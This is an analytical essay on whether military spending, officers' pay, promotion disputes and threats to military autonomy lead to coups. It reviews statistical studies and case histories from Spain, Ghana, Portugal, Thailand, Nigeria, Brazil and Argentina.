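The economist Gabriel Leon found that low military spending makes coups more likely, and that successful coups raise spending more than failed ones do, according to Bove and Nisticò's *Coups d'état and Defense Spending* (2014). He measured spending as the military burden, which is military spending as a share of GDP.

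Leon had to allow for the fact that coups might affect military spending as well as the reverse. He compared successful coups with failed ones, because countries that have coups differ from countries that don't in ways that might raise spending anyway, such as how much unrest they have. Once an attempt is under way, luck may largely decide whether it succeeds. If so, spending after failed coups indicates what spending would have been in the other countries if their coups had failed too. In a version covering 80 coups, spending rose by about 1 per cent of national output more after successful coups than after failed ones. The difference came entirely from coups against dictatorships.

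Leon concludes that armies may stage coups to get more money. But comparing military spending after successful and failed coups supports this only if both groups of plotters wanted the same things. Thompson found that coups with a corporate motive succeeded more often than others. If that is right, a larger share of the successful plotters wanted a bigger budget to begin with, and some of the difference in spending reflects their motives as well as their success.

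Leon compared each country with itself across five-year periods, to give low spending time to have an effect, and found that coups were more likely when military spending was low relative to the size of the economy. This is a good way to rule out lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, but not changes within a country that affect both spending and coups. Military spending can also fall relative to the economy because the economy has grown, in which case officers may have lost nothing except their position relative to civilians.

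### What happens to spending after a coup?

Bove and Nisticò thought that averages over many countries hid too much, so they studied 20 successful and 20 failed coups one at a time. For each, they built an artificial comparison country from real countries that had no coup in the period. A computer chose the mixture that most closely matched the coup country's military burden, income, population and other features over the ten years before the coup. They then compared the two for up to seven years after the coup and treated any gap as its effect.

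Their artificial Chile, for example, is about 28 per cent Canada, 23 per cent Malaysia, 22 per cent Sri Lanka and 16 per cent Spain, with some Gabon and traces of Nicaragua and Egypt. Before General Pinochet's coup of 1973, its burden averaged 2.068 per cent of output and the real Chile's averaged 2.070. Over the following years the real Chile's burden averaged 1.7 percentage points higher than the artificial one's, and by the end it was more than twice as high. To check whether such a gap was unusual, they ran the same procedure on countries that had no coup, and nearly all the gaps were smaller.

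Other coups had the opposite effect. After the Portuguese coup of 1974, which led to democracy, the burden averaged 2.9 points below that of the artificial Portugal. In Pakistan the burden was already falling when General Musharraf took power in 1999, and then fell faster, so he apparently did not insist on a bigger share of the economy for the army.

Bove and Nisticò conclude that successful coups tend to raise the military burden a lot, and failed ones less. Their results for individual coups support this only modestly. The average burden in the years after the coup was higher than the artificial country's in 11 of the 20 successful cases and 11 of the 20 failed ones. The median effect was about 0.27 points for successful coups and 0.12 for failed ones, and in both groups the differences between countries were far larger than that.

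Even if military spending reliably rose after coups, that would be weak evidence that a shortage of money caused them, since rulers may raise spending only to prevent another coup. Bove and Nisticò's method also can't show whether low spending led to a coup, because it compares the country with an artificial one built to have the same spending beforehand. If anything, the close match between Chile and its artificial counterpart suggests that a country could spend about 2 per cent of GDP on its military without having a coup.

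### Three million regressions

Most other studies have found weaker evidence than Leon did. Gassebner and colleagues list the results of 42 statistical studies of coups. Three of these used the military burden, and none found a statistically significant effect. Six studies used spending per soldier. Five of them found fewer coups where it was higher, but only one, by Bell in 2016, found a clearly significant effect. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it may look, because several of the studies use the same list of coups and overlapping years and so are not independent.

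One of the five is Jonathan Powell's 2012 study of the years 1961 to 2000. Bove and Nisticò cite it as evidence that military spending makes coups less likely, but Gassebner and colleagues report that its estimates for spending per soldier were negative but not consistently significant. Both descriptions can be right if the effect was significant in only some of Powell's models. He found no effect from yearly changes in spending, and neither did the two other studies that included them. His firmest result about the military was that countries with larger armies had fewer coup attempts.

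Researchers can get different results from similar data because they choose different factors to take into account. Someone who wants to show that pay matters could, consciously or not, choose the combination that makes it look important. Gassebner and colleagues addressed this problem by testing millions of combinations, a method called extreme bounds analysis.

The study used monthly data on coup attempts in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 and tested 66 factors that earlier researchers had proposed. Every model included the seven most popular: income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and three terms for the time since the last one. The study then tested each of the other 59 factors alongside every possible combination of up to three of the remaining 58, which makes 1 + 58 + 1,653 + 30,856 = 32,568 combinations per factor. Nearly all of these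 could be estimated. The study did all this twice, first comparing countries within the same region and then comparing each country only with itself. The second comparison left out eight factors that never change over time.

A factor counts as robust if more than 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lies on the same side of zero. The table gives the percentage of models in which each factor was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

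| Factor | Within regions | Within countries | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total military spending | 27.6 | 39.9 | No |
| Yearly growth in military spending | 0.1 | 4.6 | No |
| Military spending per soldier | 5.1 | 5.7 | No |
| Number of soldiers | 30.1 | 2.0 | No |
| IMF programme | 2.1 | 7.5 | No |
| Economic growth | 78.9 | 68.6 | Yes |
| Purges | 76.5 | 83.0 | Yes |
| Government crises | 97.9 | 96.9 | Yes |

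If the models were independent, a factor with no connection to coups would be significant in about 5 per cent of them by chance. This is only a rough standard because the models all use the same coups, but spending per soldier was significant no more often than that. Total spending was significant far more often, but in inconsistent directions. On average, higher total spending went with slightly fewer coups in the comparison within regions and slightly more in the comparison within countries.

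The robust factors were mostly signs of a country in trouble. Coups were more common where the economy was growing slowly, the government was in crisis or repressing its citizens, or property rights were insecure. They were less common in countries with fast population growth or democratic neighbours. A previous coup was robust only in the comparison within regions, and civil war only in the comparison within countries. Income and democracy, which researchers often include in their models, were not robust in either comparison.

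Among the robust factors, purges come closest to a corporate grievance. Each purge was associated with a monthly coup risk about 0.45 percentage points higher, an increase roughly equal to the average monthly risk for a country. But Gassebner and colleagues treat purges as a sign of general instability, and their measure doesn't separate purges of officers from purges of politicians. They also use yearly figures for purges and list no lag, so if a government survived a coup attempt in March and purged its opponents in April, the purge would count as present in March. Some of the link may therefore come from governments retaliating after coup attempts.

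Gassebner and colleagues warn that their test is very strict, so a factor that fails it may still influence coups. They also say they can establish only correlation, even for the factors that pass. They did not test the military burden, so their results don't contradict Leon's.

Their estimates do suggest, however, that the average effect of a yearly cut is probably small. If they recorded growth as a fraction, as the size of their other estimates suggests, a 20 per cent cut would raise the monthly risk by less than 0.04 percentage points even near the high end of the plausible range, which is under a tenth of the average risk. Inaccurate budget figures could hide a larger effect, and cuts may be dangerous in a few cases even if their average effect is small. Under the payoff rule, a cut changes the decision only for armies whose chance of success falls within a certain range. If a cut doubled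 the risk in one country out of twenty and did nothing in the rest, the average risk would rise by only 5 per cent, which this kind of test could easily miss.

Outside lenders can also force a government to economise. In a study of the years 1975 to 2004 that Gassebner and colleagues summarise, Casper found a higher risk of coups in countries under an IMF programme. He argued that the trigger was the lender's conditions, which left the government with less to hand out to the elites it relied on, rather than the economic crisis. If he is right, the coups were a response to lost benefits, though not necessarily the army's. As the table shows, IMF programmes did not pass the extreme bounds test. Countries usually turn to the IMF when they are already in difficulty, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conditions from that of the difficulty.

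### Governments that pay because they are afraid

Another reason for caution is that governments set military budgets with coups in mind. Suppose that paying an army well reduces the yearly risk of a coup from 10 per cent to 5. Governments that would otherwise face a 10 per cent risk pay well, and those that face only a 5 per cent risk don't. A researcher would find a 5 per cent risk in both groups and might conclude that pay makes no difference, even though it halved the risk for the governments that paid well.

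Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, studied this problem. They begin with a government that dislikes coup risk but faces no threats from its officers. Let M be military spending. Its benefit to the government is bM − (c/2)M², because each extra unit adds less security than the last. Each unit also costs 1 in other things the government could have bought, and adds r in expected harm from coups, because a bigger army has more officers who might lead one. The best level of spending is then

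M* = (b − 1 − r)/c.

If b is 101 and c is 1, raising r from 1 to 2 lowers M* from 99 to 98, so a government that is more afraid of its army makes it slightly smaller.

Now suppose the officers threaten to increase the coup risk by a proportion z unless the government increases spending by a proportion t. In the model, the government gives in if

(z − t) × r × M* > (c/2) × (t × M*)²,

where the left side is the harm from refusing and the right side is the harm from overspending. If z is 0.5, the officers can demand an increase of about 9 per cent when r is 1 and about 12 per cent when r is 2. Threats are risky, since the government may purge whoever makes them. If the officers think a threat is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 10 per cent, they stay quiet when r is 1, and spending remains at 99. When r is 2, they make the threat and spending rises to about 110. Collier and Hoeffler call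 this "grand extortion", because the army is running a protection racket with the government as its victim.

The model therefore predicts that when the risk of a coup rises, governments will cut army spending if the risk was low and increase it if the risk was already high. (This doesn't hold for all numbers, because the officers' larger share comes from a smaller budget.) To test the prediction, Collier and Hoeffler needed something that changes military spending without directly affecting coups. They used neighbouring countries' military spending, since governments tend to arm when their neighbours do. This would mislead them if conflict in neighbouring countries also caused coups at home. But Gassebner and colleagues found no robust effect on coups from wars or coups in the surrounding region, which makes it more believable that neighbours' spending doesn't affect coups directly.

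In the worldwide data, governments spent less on their militaries as the yearly risk of a coup rose to about 9 per cent, and more as it rose further. A typical country's risk was only 1.6 per cent, so few governments were above that threshold. African governments, which faced much higher risks than others, generally spent more as the risk rose.

Collier and Hoeffler found that military spending had no effect on coups worldwide. In Africa, higher spending significantly reduced the risk of a successful coup, but its effect on plots and attempts was weaker. Perhaps a well-paid army still contains officers who want to seize power, but their colleagues are less willing to help them. If so, low pay has more effect on whether a coup succeeds than on whether anyone attempts one.

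Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge another explanation for the African pattern, which is that a frightened government may spend more on a presidential guard or an armed police force to keep the army in check. They reject it because governments elsewhere respond to coup risk by cutting spending. This is not very convincing, since governments that face little risk have little reason to pay for a second army. The total budget rises under both explanations, but the regular army's officers have less to complain about if the extra money goes to the army and more if it goes to a rival force.

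Spending per soldier has a similar flaw. Collier and Hoeffler found that, for a given budget, governments facing a higher coup risk kept fewer soldiers. This raises spending per soldier in the countries where coups are most likely. If good pay prevents coups, the effect would be hard to see in these figures, which may be one reason the measure performed poorly in the extreme bounds analysis.

### What Spanish officers earned

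National totals hide a lot of detail, but historians have worked out what officers in Spain were paid. Spain had 29 coups or attempted coups between 1833 and 1874, about 0.7 a year. After the monarchy was restored in 1874, there were four failed attempts, all in the 1880s, and then none until Primo de Rivera's coup in 1923.

Sabaté, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán (2020), in *Military Wages and Coups d’État in Spain (1850-1915)*, found that a bigger military budget did not explain the decline in coups. Total military spending stayed flat as a share of the economy until the early twentieth century, and so did spending per officer. Officers' basic salaries also changed little in the early years of the restored monarchy. Taken alone, these figures suggest that money had nothing to do with the decline.

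But officers also received allowances, such as a bonus for commanding troops, which in 1860 added about a fifth to the basic pay of some colonels. Promotion also raised their pay, and promotions became more common from the 1880s. Sabaté and colleagues divided the government's total payments to commanding officers by the number of those officers, and found that average earnings rose substantially from the 1870s. These earnings rose faster than wages at La España Industrial, a large textile company, and the pay of judges, civil engineers and senior postal officials. The government also kept more officers than it needed, which somewhat reduced the army's ability to fight.

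Promotion had been one reason Spanish officers rebelled. Spain had far too many officers after its wars, so careers stalled in peacetime, and governments that took power in a coup rewarded the officers who had helped them. If ordinary service now offered the same rewards, officers had less to gain from a coup, which in the payoff rule means that S had risen relative to B.

Politics also changed as military pay improved. Before 1874, rigged elections kept the opposition out of office, so opposition politicians asked generals to put them in power. Afterwards, the two main parties agreed to take turns in government, an arrangement called the *turno pacífico*, and most politicians no longer needed the army. Many historians think this explains the decline in coups. Sabaté and colleagues reply that although it explains why politicians stopped asking for the army's help, it doesn't explain why officers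 became unwilling to give it. The agreement excluded the Republicans, who kept looking for military help, but most generals turned them down.

Sabaté and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically, and found fewer coups both when officers earned more relative to civilians and when the party agreement was working well. In one of their models, the probability of a coup in a given year falls from 0.8 to 0.001 as the ratio of officers' pay to civilian pay rises from its lowest level, 0.96 in 1873, to its highest, 1.46 in 1915. Pay alone probably did not have such a large effect. They had only 65 yearly observations for ten explanatory variables, and advise caution for that reason. They also had to estimate officers' pay for the years between their benchmark dates. Pay was generally low in the period with most of the coups and high in the period with few, so its effect is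 hard to separate from that of anything else that changed in the mid-1870s.

Officers still seemed dissatisfied with their pay. In 1886 an article in the newspaper *El Correo Militar* claimed that officers lived in misery and warned that this would lead to another coup. In 1898 *La Correspondencia Militar* called their salaries miserable. Average earnings had been rising for years, though junior officers may have gained less than the average suggests. Both papers also praised the government when it improved officers' careers, and Sabaté and colleagues compare the relationship to permanent bargaining. Complaints about pay would have been a poor warning sign, because they were common throughout a period in which coups had nearly disappeared.

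### Ghana in 1966 and 1972

Ghana had two successful coups in six years, and complaints about money were among the motives for both. In February 1966, soldiers and police overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah while he was travelling in Asia. The regular army was short of equipment, and its officers resented the better treatment of Nkrumah's presidential guard. But Nkrumah had also run up large debts and turned the country into a one-party state, which gave the plotters plenty of other reasons to act. Poor supplies may also have mattered less to them than the existence of a rival force.

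The complaint was plainer in January 1972, when Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew the elected prime minister, Kofi Busia. Acheampong said that Busia had taken away the few amenities soldiers had enjoyed even under Nkrumah. Coup-makers seldom admit to caring about their perks, so we have some reason to believe him. But losing a few allowances would barely change a national budget, so a researcher looking only at total spending could easily miss the grievance.

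Even so, the cuts may not have been decisive. Busia was trying to save money across the government because the economy was in crisis, and only weeks earlier he had sharply devalued the currency, which made imports more expensive for everyone. The crisis both gave officers a grievance and made the government unpopular enough to overthrow. If Busia had devalued the currency without cutting the army's allowances, Acheampong would have had one less reason to rebel but much the same chance of success.

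## Do disputes over promotions and dismissals precede coup attempts?

Disputes over promotion have preceded several coups and plots, including the 1974 overthrow of the Portuguese dictatorship by a movement that began as such a dispute. Promotion affects officers' pay. Spanish officers' earnings, for example, rose in the late nineteenth century partly because the government promoted more of them. Promotion also decides who commands troops and who has to leave the army. It is harder to show that disputes over promotion cause coups, partly because the officers who win promotion are also best placed to seize power.

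### Why promotion matters so much to officers

An army has few senior posts and fills nearly all of them from its own ranks. A dissatisfied officer has no other army in the country to join, and civilian employers have little use for someone who commands artillery. Officers also face fixed retirement ages. In Thailand they must retire at 60 and can often reach the highest posts only in their last few years, according to *Military Factions and Coups* (Johansson and Engvall, 2022).

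Suppose an army promotes captains by seniority and needs ten new majors a year. A captain who is fiftieth in the queue will wait five years. If the government places 30 other officers ahead of him, he will wait eight years through no fault of his own. The delay may also keep him from reaching a higher rank later, and none of this will appear in budget figures.

Promotion also differs from pay because a government can raise everyone's pay but can't give everyone the same post. In 1937 the Portuguese dictator Salazar ended promotion by seniority for officers above lieutenant and lowered the retirement age. Olivas Osuna (2014) explains in *The deep roots of the Carnation Revolution* that this forced out many senior officers who had questioned his power, which gave them a grievance. It also pleased younger officers, whose careers had stalled behind a surplus of officers left over from the First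 World War, and gave them a reason to be loyal.

Most promotion grievances are therefore personal or factional, and they are very common. If one colonel in five becomes a general, four in five will be disappointed, whether or not their army has coups. A rule change that harms hundreds of officers at once is rarer, and Portugal made one in 1973.

### The Portuguese captains

By 1973 Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Africa for twelve years. Its armed forces had grown from 40,000 men in 1961 to more than 200,000. Few young men wanted to attend the Military Academy, so the army depended on conscript officers, many of them former university students.

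On 13 July the government issued Decree-Law 353/73, which allowed conscript officers who had served one tour in the war to become career officers after an intensive two-semester course at the Academy. Academy graduates complained that the conscripts were overtaking them, and the conscripts replied that they were the ones being treated unfairly. The graduates' protest was factional in the sense used here, because one group of officers stood to gain what another would lose, though historians usually call it corporate.

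Nunes de Carvalho, Lourenço and Rezola (2024), in *A primeira reunião do Movimento dos Capitães* ("The first meeting of the Captains' Movement"), describe how the protest spread. The government amended the decree on 20 August to calm senior officers. The next day, 51 career officers met secretly in Bissau, in Portuguese Guinea. A week later they wrote to the president and prime minister that the decree had wounded their prestige and dignity. On 9 September, 136 officers met on a farm near Alcáçovas and drew up a petition. About 300 officers in Portugal signed it, along with 97 in Angola and 105 in Mozambique.

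Vasco Lourenço, the captain who coordinated the Alcáçovas meeting, later wrote that most of those present had come to protest against the decrees. Others hoped to use the discontent to end the war. One of the captains would have benefited from the decrees, so he can't have come to protect his own promotion prospects. Political discontent also predated the dispute. In June, before the first decree, more than 400 career officers had signed a statement refusing to recognise a pro-war veterans' congress.

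The officers soon got what they had asked for. On 6 October they agreed to resign together unless the government repealed the decrees, which the army minister suspended on 12 October. On 7 November Marcelo Caetano, Salazar's successor as prime minister, dismissed the defence and army ministers. According to Lourenço, the government also promoted more than 200 officers and announced the largest pay rise in the army's history, nearly 100 per cent for captains and colonels.

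### When did the protest become political?

The movement continued anyway. *A reunião de Óbidos, 1 de dezembro de 1973* ("The Óbidos meeting"; Daniel, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024) reproduces some of the movement's documents, which show the change taking place over about five weeks. A circular of 1 November described the movement as free of any political character, and said that once the decrees were gone, the officers would turn to other matters affecting the prestige and future of the armed forces.

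On 24 November, at a meeting of 45 officers, Lieutenant Colonel Luís Ataíde Banazol openly proposed a coup. He told the others that the decrees were worthless and a waste of their energy, and that their real problem was a regime leading them to disaster in Africa.

A week later, about 170 delegates met at Óbidos and considered whether to seize power and hand it to a junta that would democratise the country, press the government to hold free elections and a referendum on the colonies, or limit themselves to military demands. A coup had a good deal of support, but the delegates chose the last option. Seven weeks after the government suspended the decrees, the movement as a whole had still not chosen to overthrow it.

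Some of its leaders had gone further. On 5 December a smaller meeting again rejected a coup, but decided to make professional demands that the government would be unable to meet, in order to bring about its resignation or, eventually, a coup. From then on, a minister who read only the demands would have seen a dispute about working conditions. The government kept treating the protest as corporate, and promised its pay rise when pay was no longer the main issue.

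On 5 March 1974, about 200 members of the Portuguese captains' movement approved a political programme calling for democracy, development and decolonisation. The government then dismissed two popular generals, Spínola and Costa Gomes, who had refused to join a public display of loyalty to Caetano on 14 March. At a meeting in Óbidos, the captains had already chosen both men as future leaders. On 16 March soldiers at Caldas da Rainha attempted a rebellion, which failed, and the authorities arrested about 150 of them. The timing suggests that the dismissals helped to trigger this attempt, though the movement had approved its programme eleven days earlier. On 25 April the movement's junior officers took Lisbon, and the regime fell within a day.

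### Why didn't the concessions work?

The officers may not have trusted the concessions, because the minister had suspended the decrees rather than repealing them. The circular of 1 November still set a deadline for repeal. This commitment problem may explain why the movement survived the autumn, but it doesn't explain why officers who had feared for their seniority began to demand decolonisation.

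The concessions may also have changed who stayed. Lourenço recalls that a few officers quit once the decrees were gone, because they had cared about nothing else. Those who stayed would have been more political on average, even if nobody had changed his mind. But he says very few left, so this can explain only part of the change.

The decree also gave officers a safe reason to meet. Portugal had a secret police, and a meeting about seniority was much easier to defend than one about the war. By October the movement had committees and delegates from almost every unit, and it had seen the government back down, so p in the payoff rule had risen. Olivas Osuna calls the decree an "excuse" for the officers' meetings, at which the possibility of a coup gradually became clear. He counts up to twenty military plots and coup attempts in Portugal between 1926 and 1974, and thinks a political settlement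 of the colonial wars might have prevented this one. The promotion dispute explains how the captains organised in 1973 better than it explains why they overthrew the regime.

Officers writing under a dictatorship had good reason to call themselves apolitical. Lourenço, looking back as a hero of the revolution, has reason to stress its political aims. The vote at Óbidos is better evidence of the officers' motives, because the delegates were deciding what to do, not explaining themselves to the public.

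### Thailand's factions

We can't tell from one case whether promotion disputes usually matter. Johansson and Engvall studied the Thai army's annual reshuffles from 1968 to 2018, using the appointments announced in the government's gazette. They identified eight factions, most of them groups of officers who had trained or served together, and measured each faction's strength as its share of the top posts. Those posts included army commander, the commander's deputies and commander of the First Army Region, whose troops are close enough to Bangkok to seize it.

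Stronger factions were more likely to take part in the seven coups and coup attempts of the period. In the main models, a faction with 40 per cent of the top posts, the highest share in the data, had roughly 6 to 16 times the odds of staging a coup that a faction with none had. Changes in military spending had no significant effect.

Promotion changes an officer's opportunities as well as his satisfaction. The weak factions, whose members were losing the competition for posts, might therefore be less likely to rebel than we would expect if blocked promotion were the main motive. Take the payoffs used earlier, with 150 for a successful coup and −50 for a failed one. A colonel with an S of 60 and a p of 0.5 does not rebel, because an attempt is worth only 50 to him. If the army gives him command of troops near the capital, his S might rise to 100 and his p to 0.8. An attempt is then worth 110,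 so the promotion has made him both more content and more likely to rebel.

Johansson and Engvall found no sign that the link runs the other way, with successful plotters giving themselves the best posts. Past coups had no significant effect on a faction's later strength, and the factions behind coups soon lost their lead. Johansson and Engvall suggest that coup leaders leave for ministries or reach retirement age, and have to share military posts with other factions in return for support.

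The evidence that strength comes first is less consistent. Johansson and Engvall write that past strength is positively related to coups at every interval except four years, but their table also shows small negative estimates at one and three years. The significant estimates are positive at two and five years and negative at four. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and with so few coups it may be partly chance.

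The results don't rule out grievance either. A faction at the height of its power may expect to lose it when its leaders turn 60 or a hostile government carries out the next reshuffle, and may therefore have a reason to act first. The study counts the posts each faction held, not the posts its members expected to lose or had just failed to get. A direct test would compare coup attempts in years when the government passed over many officers with those in years when it followed the usual order of promotion.

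### Nigeria's stalled colonel

In October 2025 Nigeria's military announced that it had arrested sixteen officers for indiscipline. It said their grievances came from repeated failure in promotion examinations and a sense that their careers had stalled (Aleke, *Military Arrests 16 Officers for Breach of Regulations*, 2025). The military at first dismissed reports of a coup plot, then confirmed in January 2026 that investigators had found one (Naija News, *Alleged Coup Plot*, 2026). Powell and Thyne's list would not include the case because the alleged plotters never made an open attempt.

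The alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, had twice missed promotion to brigadier general. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* quotes his statements to investigators. He said junior officers urged him to revive the plot after he missed promotion the second time, in 2024, because they feared the army would retire him early.

However, his career can't easily explain how the plot began. According to Premium Times' *Nigeria: Suspected Coup Plotters Planned to Truncate Buhari's Handing Over to Tinubu* (2026), the conspirators first planned to act on 29 May 2023, the day of President Tinubu's inauguration, but postponed because they lacked money and logistics. That was before he missed promotion for the second time. The same report links the plot's revival to large payments in 2025, allegedly from a former state governor, who denies involvement.

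Ma'aji said that the missed promotion was not his main motive and blamed corruption, insecurity and economic hardship, according to Adogla-Bessa's *Top army officer explains why he plotted coup against President Tinubu*. The defence minister said in September 2026 that the plotters had acted "for money alone", according to Premium Times' *Nigeria: Coup Plot Real* (2026). Each explanation suits whoever gave it. The military cited stalled careers while it was denying a plot, which made the arrests look like a disciplinary matter. The minister's charge of greed discredits the accused, and Ma'aji's own account makes him look patriotic.

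The statements are also in dispute. According to *Military postpones ruling in alleged coup plot trial against Tinubu* (Omonobi, 2026), some officers before a court martial say intelligence officials made them copy prepared confessions, and the court had postponed its ruling on the matter four times by the end of September. In November, the judge in a separate civilian trial of six other defendants rejected similar claims and admitted their statements. That trial was to resume in December.

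Promotion seems to have mattered a lot to Ma'aji. By his account, the army chief lured him to his arrest by offering to discuss it, and he drove there at once in high spirits. If he had been promoted in 2024, he might have lost interest in the plot, or he might have carried on as a brigadier general with more officers under him.

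## Do threats to officers' autonomy precede coup attempts?

Officers want to decide promotions, training and punishments among themselves, and in some countries they also claim a share in governing. Brazil's coup of 1964 began four days after the president bypassed naval officers to pardon mutinous sailors. But Argentina's government took far more autonomy from its officers in the 1980s and survived, and nobody has measured autonomy well enough to tell which case is more typical.

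### Professional and political autonomy

*Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America* (Pion-Berlin, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Institutional autonomy is the military's control over its own profession, such as how it trains recruits and what rules of conduct it enforces. A minister who rewrites the military academy's syllabus reduces this kind. Political autonomy is the military's power to defy civilians or take over decisions that belong to them, which a minister can reduce by removing generals from the cabinet.

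A government can reduce the military's autonomy in some areas and leave it intact in others. Pion-Berlin rated the military's control over twelve areas in five South American countries that had recently left military rule. Argentina's officers had little control over the budget, the size of the forces, senior appointments, the defence ministry, intelligence or internal security. But they still had a high degree of control over education, doctrine and junior promotions.

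Officers and civilians may disagree about what threatens the military as an institution. The lecture notes *Alfred Stepan's Institutional Theory* summarise Stepan's view that the military responds to threats to itself as an institution, and that South American militaries came to count more and more things among their institutional interests. Officers who have run the intelligence service for twenty years may see losing it as an attack on the army. Civilian prosecutors regard trials for torture as ordinary law enforcement, but according to Pion-Berlin, officers fear that charges against a few of them will implicate others along the chain of command and damage the whole institution.

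### Brazil in March 1964

João Goulart became president of Brazil in 1961, after the military ministers tried and failed to keep him out. His supporters on the left included many enlisted men. Sailors could not vote and needed their officers' permission to marry. In 1962 some of them founded an association, which the navy refused to recognise. On 25 March 1964 its members met at a union building in Rio de Janeiro to mark its second anniversary. After hearing that the navy had ordered their leaders' arrest, they refused to leave until it met their demands.

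The navy minister ordered the unarmed sailors back to their units and then decided to storm the building. The commander of the marines refused to attack and lost his post, and some of the marines who went joined the sailors. The authorities called off a second assault so that Goulart could negotiate. He ended the revolt on 27 March by granting the sailors amnesty and appointing a new navy minister.

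The amnesty, rather than the sailors' disobedience itself, gave officers a grievance against the government, because the president had taken over their decision about whom to punish. It may also have made them worry about their future power. Officers can threaten a government only if their men obey them, and the men had just learned that the president might protect them if they disobeyed. Like a plan to disband the army, this gave officers a reason to act soon. On 30 March Goulart ignored warnings and addressed a meeting of sergeants in Rio. The coup began the next day and had succeeded by 1 April.

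Pion-Berlin blames the coup on Goulart's "reckless, overt meddling" in the armed forces' internal affairs. The timing supports him, but some officers had been plotting for much longer. General Golbery do Couto e Silva, one of the conspirators, later estimated that in 1963 about 10 per cent of senior officers actively wanted to overthrow Goulart and 10 to 20 per cent actively supported him. The other 70 to 80 per cent respected his legal position or stayed out of it. The attempt to block him in 1961 had split the army, and few officers wanted to repeat it. In early March 1964 many people still expected a coup to start a civil war lasting two or three months. Since Goulart fell within two days, most of the uncommitted officers must have decided not to fight for him.

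Other events besides the amnesty could have changed their minds. At a rally on 13 March, Goulart had announced the seizure of underused land and the nationalisation of private oil refineries, and called for changes to a constitution he described as obsolete. His brother-in-law Leonel Brizola told the same crowd that a new assembly of peasants, workers, sergeants and nationalist officers should replace Congress. These proposals weakened the case for defending Goulart as the constitutional president. Six days later, a huge crowd marched against him in São Paulo. Golbery had said that the armed forces would move only if public opinion was clearly on their side, and the march suggested that much of it was.

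Differences in who plotted also suggest motives other than concern about discipline. Brazil had 102 generals on active service at the time of the coup. Of those who had attended the Higher War College, 60 per cent actively conspired, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. These figures rely on the recollections of three leading participants. The college taught that Brazil's security depended on economic development under a strong central government. The amnesty threatened the authority of every general, so it can't explain why the college's graduates were four times as likely to plot.

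The amnesty may still explain why the plot succeeded. Suppose that, under the payoff rule, the conspirators need a 0.75 chance of success, and that their chance is 0.5 if most other officers resist and 0.8 if those officers stand aside. If the amnesty persuades the others to stand aside, the conspirators will attempt a coup even if they are no angrier than before. Several officers whom Goulart had appointed to important commands for their loyalty did join the coup, although some had been plotting earlier.

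If Goulart had let the navy punish the sailors, the coup would probably have come later or met more resistance, and it might not have come at all. A presidential election was due in October 1965, and three powerful governors who opposed him wanted to run in it, so they had a reason to wait as long as they believed Goulart would let it take place. The sailors' amnesty was probably an important trigger, but it can't explain the conspiracy. The armed forces then kept power until 1985, much longer than they needed to restore discipline in the navy.

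### Argentina from 1983 to 1990

Argentina's military government collapsed after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983. Within a year he had removed all the generals who had held that rank under the dictatorship. A court tried the members of the dictatorship's three juntas in 1985. Alfonsín's government also put a single defence ministry under a civilian and downgraded the commanders-in-chief to chiefs of staff.

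Pion-Berlin reports that defence spending fell by 40 per cent between 1983 and 1986, the largest reduction of any country with a defence budget above 100 million dollars. The number of personnel fell by 49 per cent between 1983 and 1987. If both changes had happened over the same period, spending per soldier would have risen by about 18 per cent (0.60/0.51 = 1.18). A study that used spending per soldier to look for grievances could therefore have missed these cuts.

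Argentine officers led several uprisings between 1987 and 1990 and demanded an end to the prosecutions. Whether these were coup attempts is disputed. *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Sikkink and Walling, 2007) refers to failed coup attempts against Alfonsín. Pion-Berlin thinks the rebels generally wanted to resolve a crisis in their profession, not to undermine the constitutional order, which would make the uprisings mutinies. The rebels' demands fit his reading better. If the uprisings were coup attempts, Argentina is strong evidence that threats to autonomy precede them, but if they were mutinies, it is one of the best counterexamples.

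The mutineers got much of what they wanted on the trials. In June 1987, about two months after the first uprising, Congress passed a "due obedience" law that exempted most officers below the highest ranks from prosecution, on the ground that they had been following orders. Carlos Menem, who succeeded Alfonsín in 1989, pardoned many others, including the convicted junta leaders. But Alfonsín had wanted to limit the trials before the mutinies, so the uprisings may only have hastened or widened the concession.

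They won less on other matters. Alfonsín kept cutting defence for nearly four years despite the army's objections, and Pion-Berlin still rated the army's control over budgets and senior appointments as low in 1992. The immunity did not last. Sikkink and Walling note that the Argentine Supreme Court declared the amnesty laws unconstitutional in 2005. Officers who doubted in 1987 that civilians would keep such a promise were right, but by 2005 the military was too discredited to do much about it.

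The army was already weak in 1983 because defeat had left it divided and demoralised, and its years in power had turned the public against it. Pion-Berlin adds that many officers blamed military rule for damaging their own institution and did not want it to return. In the payoff rule, both p and B were low. The army's weakness also helps to explain why it had so many grievances, since a stronger army might have prevented the trials and the cuts. Governments will tend to harm officers' interests most where officers are least able to retaliate.

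### Do human rights trials provoke coups?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many scholars warned new democracies that putting soldiers on trial could provoke a coup. Sikkink and Walling tested this using records of trials from 1979 to 2004. They counted country trial years, or years in which a country had at least one such trial under way. Seventeen Latin American countries had 121 of these.

They counted only three coups in the region since 1978, in Peru in 1992, Ecuador in 2000 and Haiti in 2004, and concluded that trials had provoked none of them. According to their table of dates, none of the three countries was holding trials in the year of its coup. Peru's was a "self-coup", in which President Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support. Powell and Thyne would not count it, because Fujimori stayed in office.

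Even if we accept this list, the absence of coups in 121 country trial years makes it unlikely that trials cause a very large increase in the risk of a coup, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If the risk of a successful coup was 1 per cent a year without trials, the chance of seeing no coups in 121 years would be about 30 per cent if trials made no difference and about 9 per cent if they doubled the risk.

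The list also seems incomplete. Haiti's army overthrew President Aristide in 1991, two years after trials there, and Suriname's army removed its government in 1990, a year after trials. The list also leaves out failed attempts, such as the two in Venezuela in 1992, a year after trials there. These cases don't show that trials caused the coups or the failed attempts, and there were plenty of other reasons for them. But we can't treat the count as a complete record of what followed trials.

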